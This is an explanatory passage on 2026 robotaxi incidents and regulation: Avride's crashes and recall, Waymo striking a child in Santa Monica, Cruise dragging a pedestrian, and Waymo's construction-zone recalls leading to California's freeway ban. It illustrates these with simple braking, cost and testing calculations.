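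Another car hit the door of a parked truck, causing the only reported injury, which was minor. A third merged into a van while avoiding a truck, as Jones describes in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026). A test that checked only whether the third car missed the truck would have counted this as a success.

All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, but Jones found only one report of a monitor trying to intervene. A person watching a car that usually drives well may have very little time to notice that it is about to pass too close. According to *NHTSA Opens Probe into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (Shepardson, 2026), NHTSA wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

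In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because they might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, and it planned to update all of them by the end of the month. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* summarises the recall and includes Avride's response that incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to mileage. As summarised there, the recall addresses movements towards other vehicles and does not mention the stationary objects.

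### A child in Santa Monica and a pedestrian in San Francisco

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the child came out from behind a double-parked SUV and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. The child had minor injuries, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

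By Waymo's account, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the child. This cut its kinetic energy to about an eighth and made the impact much less severe. The account isn't enough to determine whether 17 mph was slow enough for the place. When a car brakes at a given constant rate, the drop in the square of its speed depends only on the braking distance. Here the drop was 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 is about 15.9. A car approaching at just under 16 mph, with the same braking over the same distance, would have stopped before reaching the child.

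This calculation uses Waymo's figures and assumes that braking would have begun at the same point. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. On 20 November 2026, The Straits Times reported no finding from either.

A car can also do further harm after a collision. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. It then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet (6 m), according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

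The rule "do not run into objects" does not cover what to do after contact. Some simulated training also leaves this out. In CAD2RL, a run ended as soon as the drone hit something, so the policy got no practice in what to do next. This gap in training has not been established as a cause of the Cruise case. In practice, a car that may have hit somebody should stay still until it has good evidence that nobody is underneath.

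### Correcting the construction-zone fault

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is the most fully documented public case of a robotaxi fault and its correction. The dates up to June come from the company's amended recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix six times |
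| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | The vehicles receive new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
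| 29 July | Freeway service starts to return, beginning in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |

The filing lists two possible failures: the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second failure could result from obeying the rule against running into objects. A closed lane may be the emptiest part of the road, and the gaps between cones can be wide enough for a car, so a planner that only avoids objects may choose the closed lane.

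Suppose a planner gives a cost of 2 points to staying in a crowded, merging lane. Entering a closed lane costs c points, and q is the probability that the software assigns to the lane being closed. The car changes lanes when

qc < 2.

If q = 0.1 and c = 10, the expected loss is 1 and the car enters because it has not recognised the closure. If q = 0.9 and c = 2, the expected loss is 1.8 and the car enters although it has almost certainly recognised the closure. The car stays out only when q = 0.9 and c = 10, which gives an expected loss of 9. If only one of the two values is corrected, the other can still cause the same mistake.

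In Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Koopman suggests that Waymo's move to end-to-end software, which learns from examples, is a further cause, and that its cars have since had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones. That would be a clear case of distribution shift, with familiar objects in an unusual arrangement. But Koopman is an outside expert, and no investigation has confirmed his suggestion.

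While engineers look for the cause of a failure, a company can restrict its cars' *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions in which it intends them to drive. This works quickly because the cars encounter the hazard less often without needing better software. Freeways are easy to exclude because their locations are fixed and mapped.

Floods are harder to exclude, because a restriction based on weather and maps fails when water collects somewhere that nobody predicted. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The following month, two of its cars still stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. In a letter about the recall, NHTSA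 noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required an amended report once the remedy was ready.

The June software update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. These two changes correspond to q and c in the example. The update also made cars slow down when they might already be inside a zone. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help cars that had entered a construction zone.

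Remote help has limits at freeway speed, because a car travelling at 70 mph covers about 310 m in 10 seconds, compared with 110 m at 25 mph. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 7 m/s², a car at 70 mph needs about 86 m to stop, six times as far as at 25 mph. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, says the main difficulties of freeways are speed and the delay in remote assistance. He also thinks that most human drivers would have handled the incidents without trouble.

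**Retest and return.** The amended filing describes the changes but contains no test results. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3,000 encounters with closures, without entering any, to show before the return with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000. Ordinary freeway miles do not count towards this total, and the closures have to be as varied as real ones.

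Waymo restarted freeway operations nine days after it began installing the update. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The later incidents show that the correction was incomplete, but it may still have had some effect. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier period, and its service area grew in August. Nobody can tell whether the failure rate rose or fell without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

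Clubic reports that the last three incidents happened three days after Waymo had tried to reduce this risk by adjusting where its cars could drive.

### California's freeway order

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its order on 11 November 2026, and it became public on 17 November. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two recent incidents. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the first to 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The second happened the next day, when a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

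Californian police use this manoeuvre, called a *traffic break*, to make room for work such as clearing debris. Patrol cars put on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one soon after moving to California. He had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because that seemed the obvious thing to do. The Waymo car stayed back only after several officers blocked its path with their vehicles.

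A car could break a traffic rule here without breaking the rule against running into objects, because the road ahead of the patrol cars was clear. The danger was to the workers the police were protecting, who may walk onto a freeway because they believe no traffic can reach them.

The order applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless service and driverless testing and has no end date, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV can restrict one part of a company's service under rules it adopted in April, so Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on California's surface streets.

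Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, although it continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents and was still working on a remedy. Its cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).
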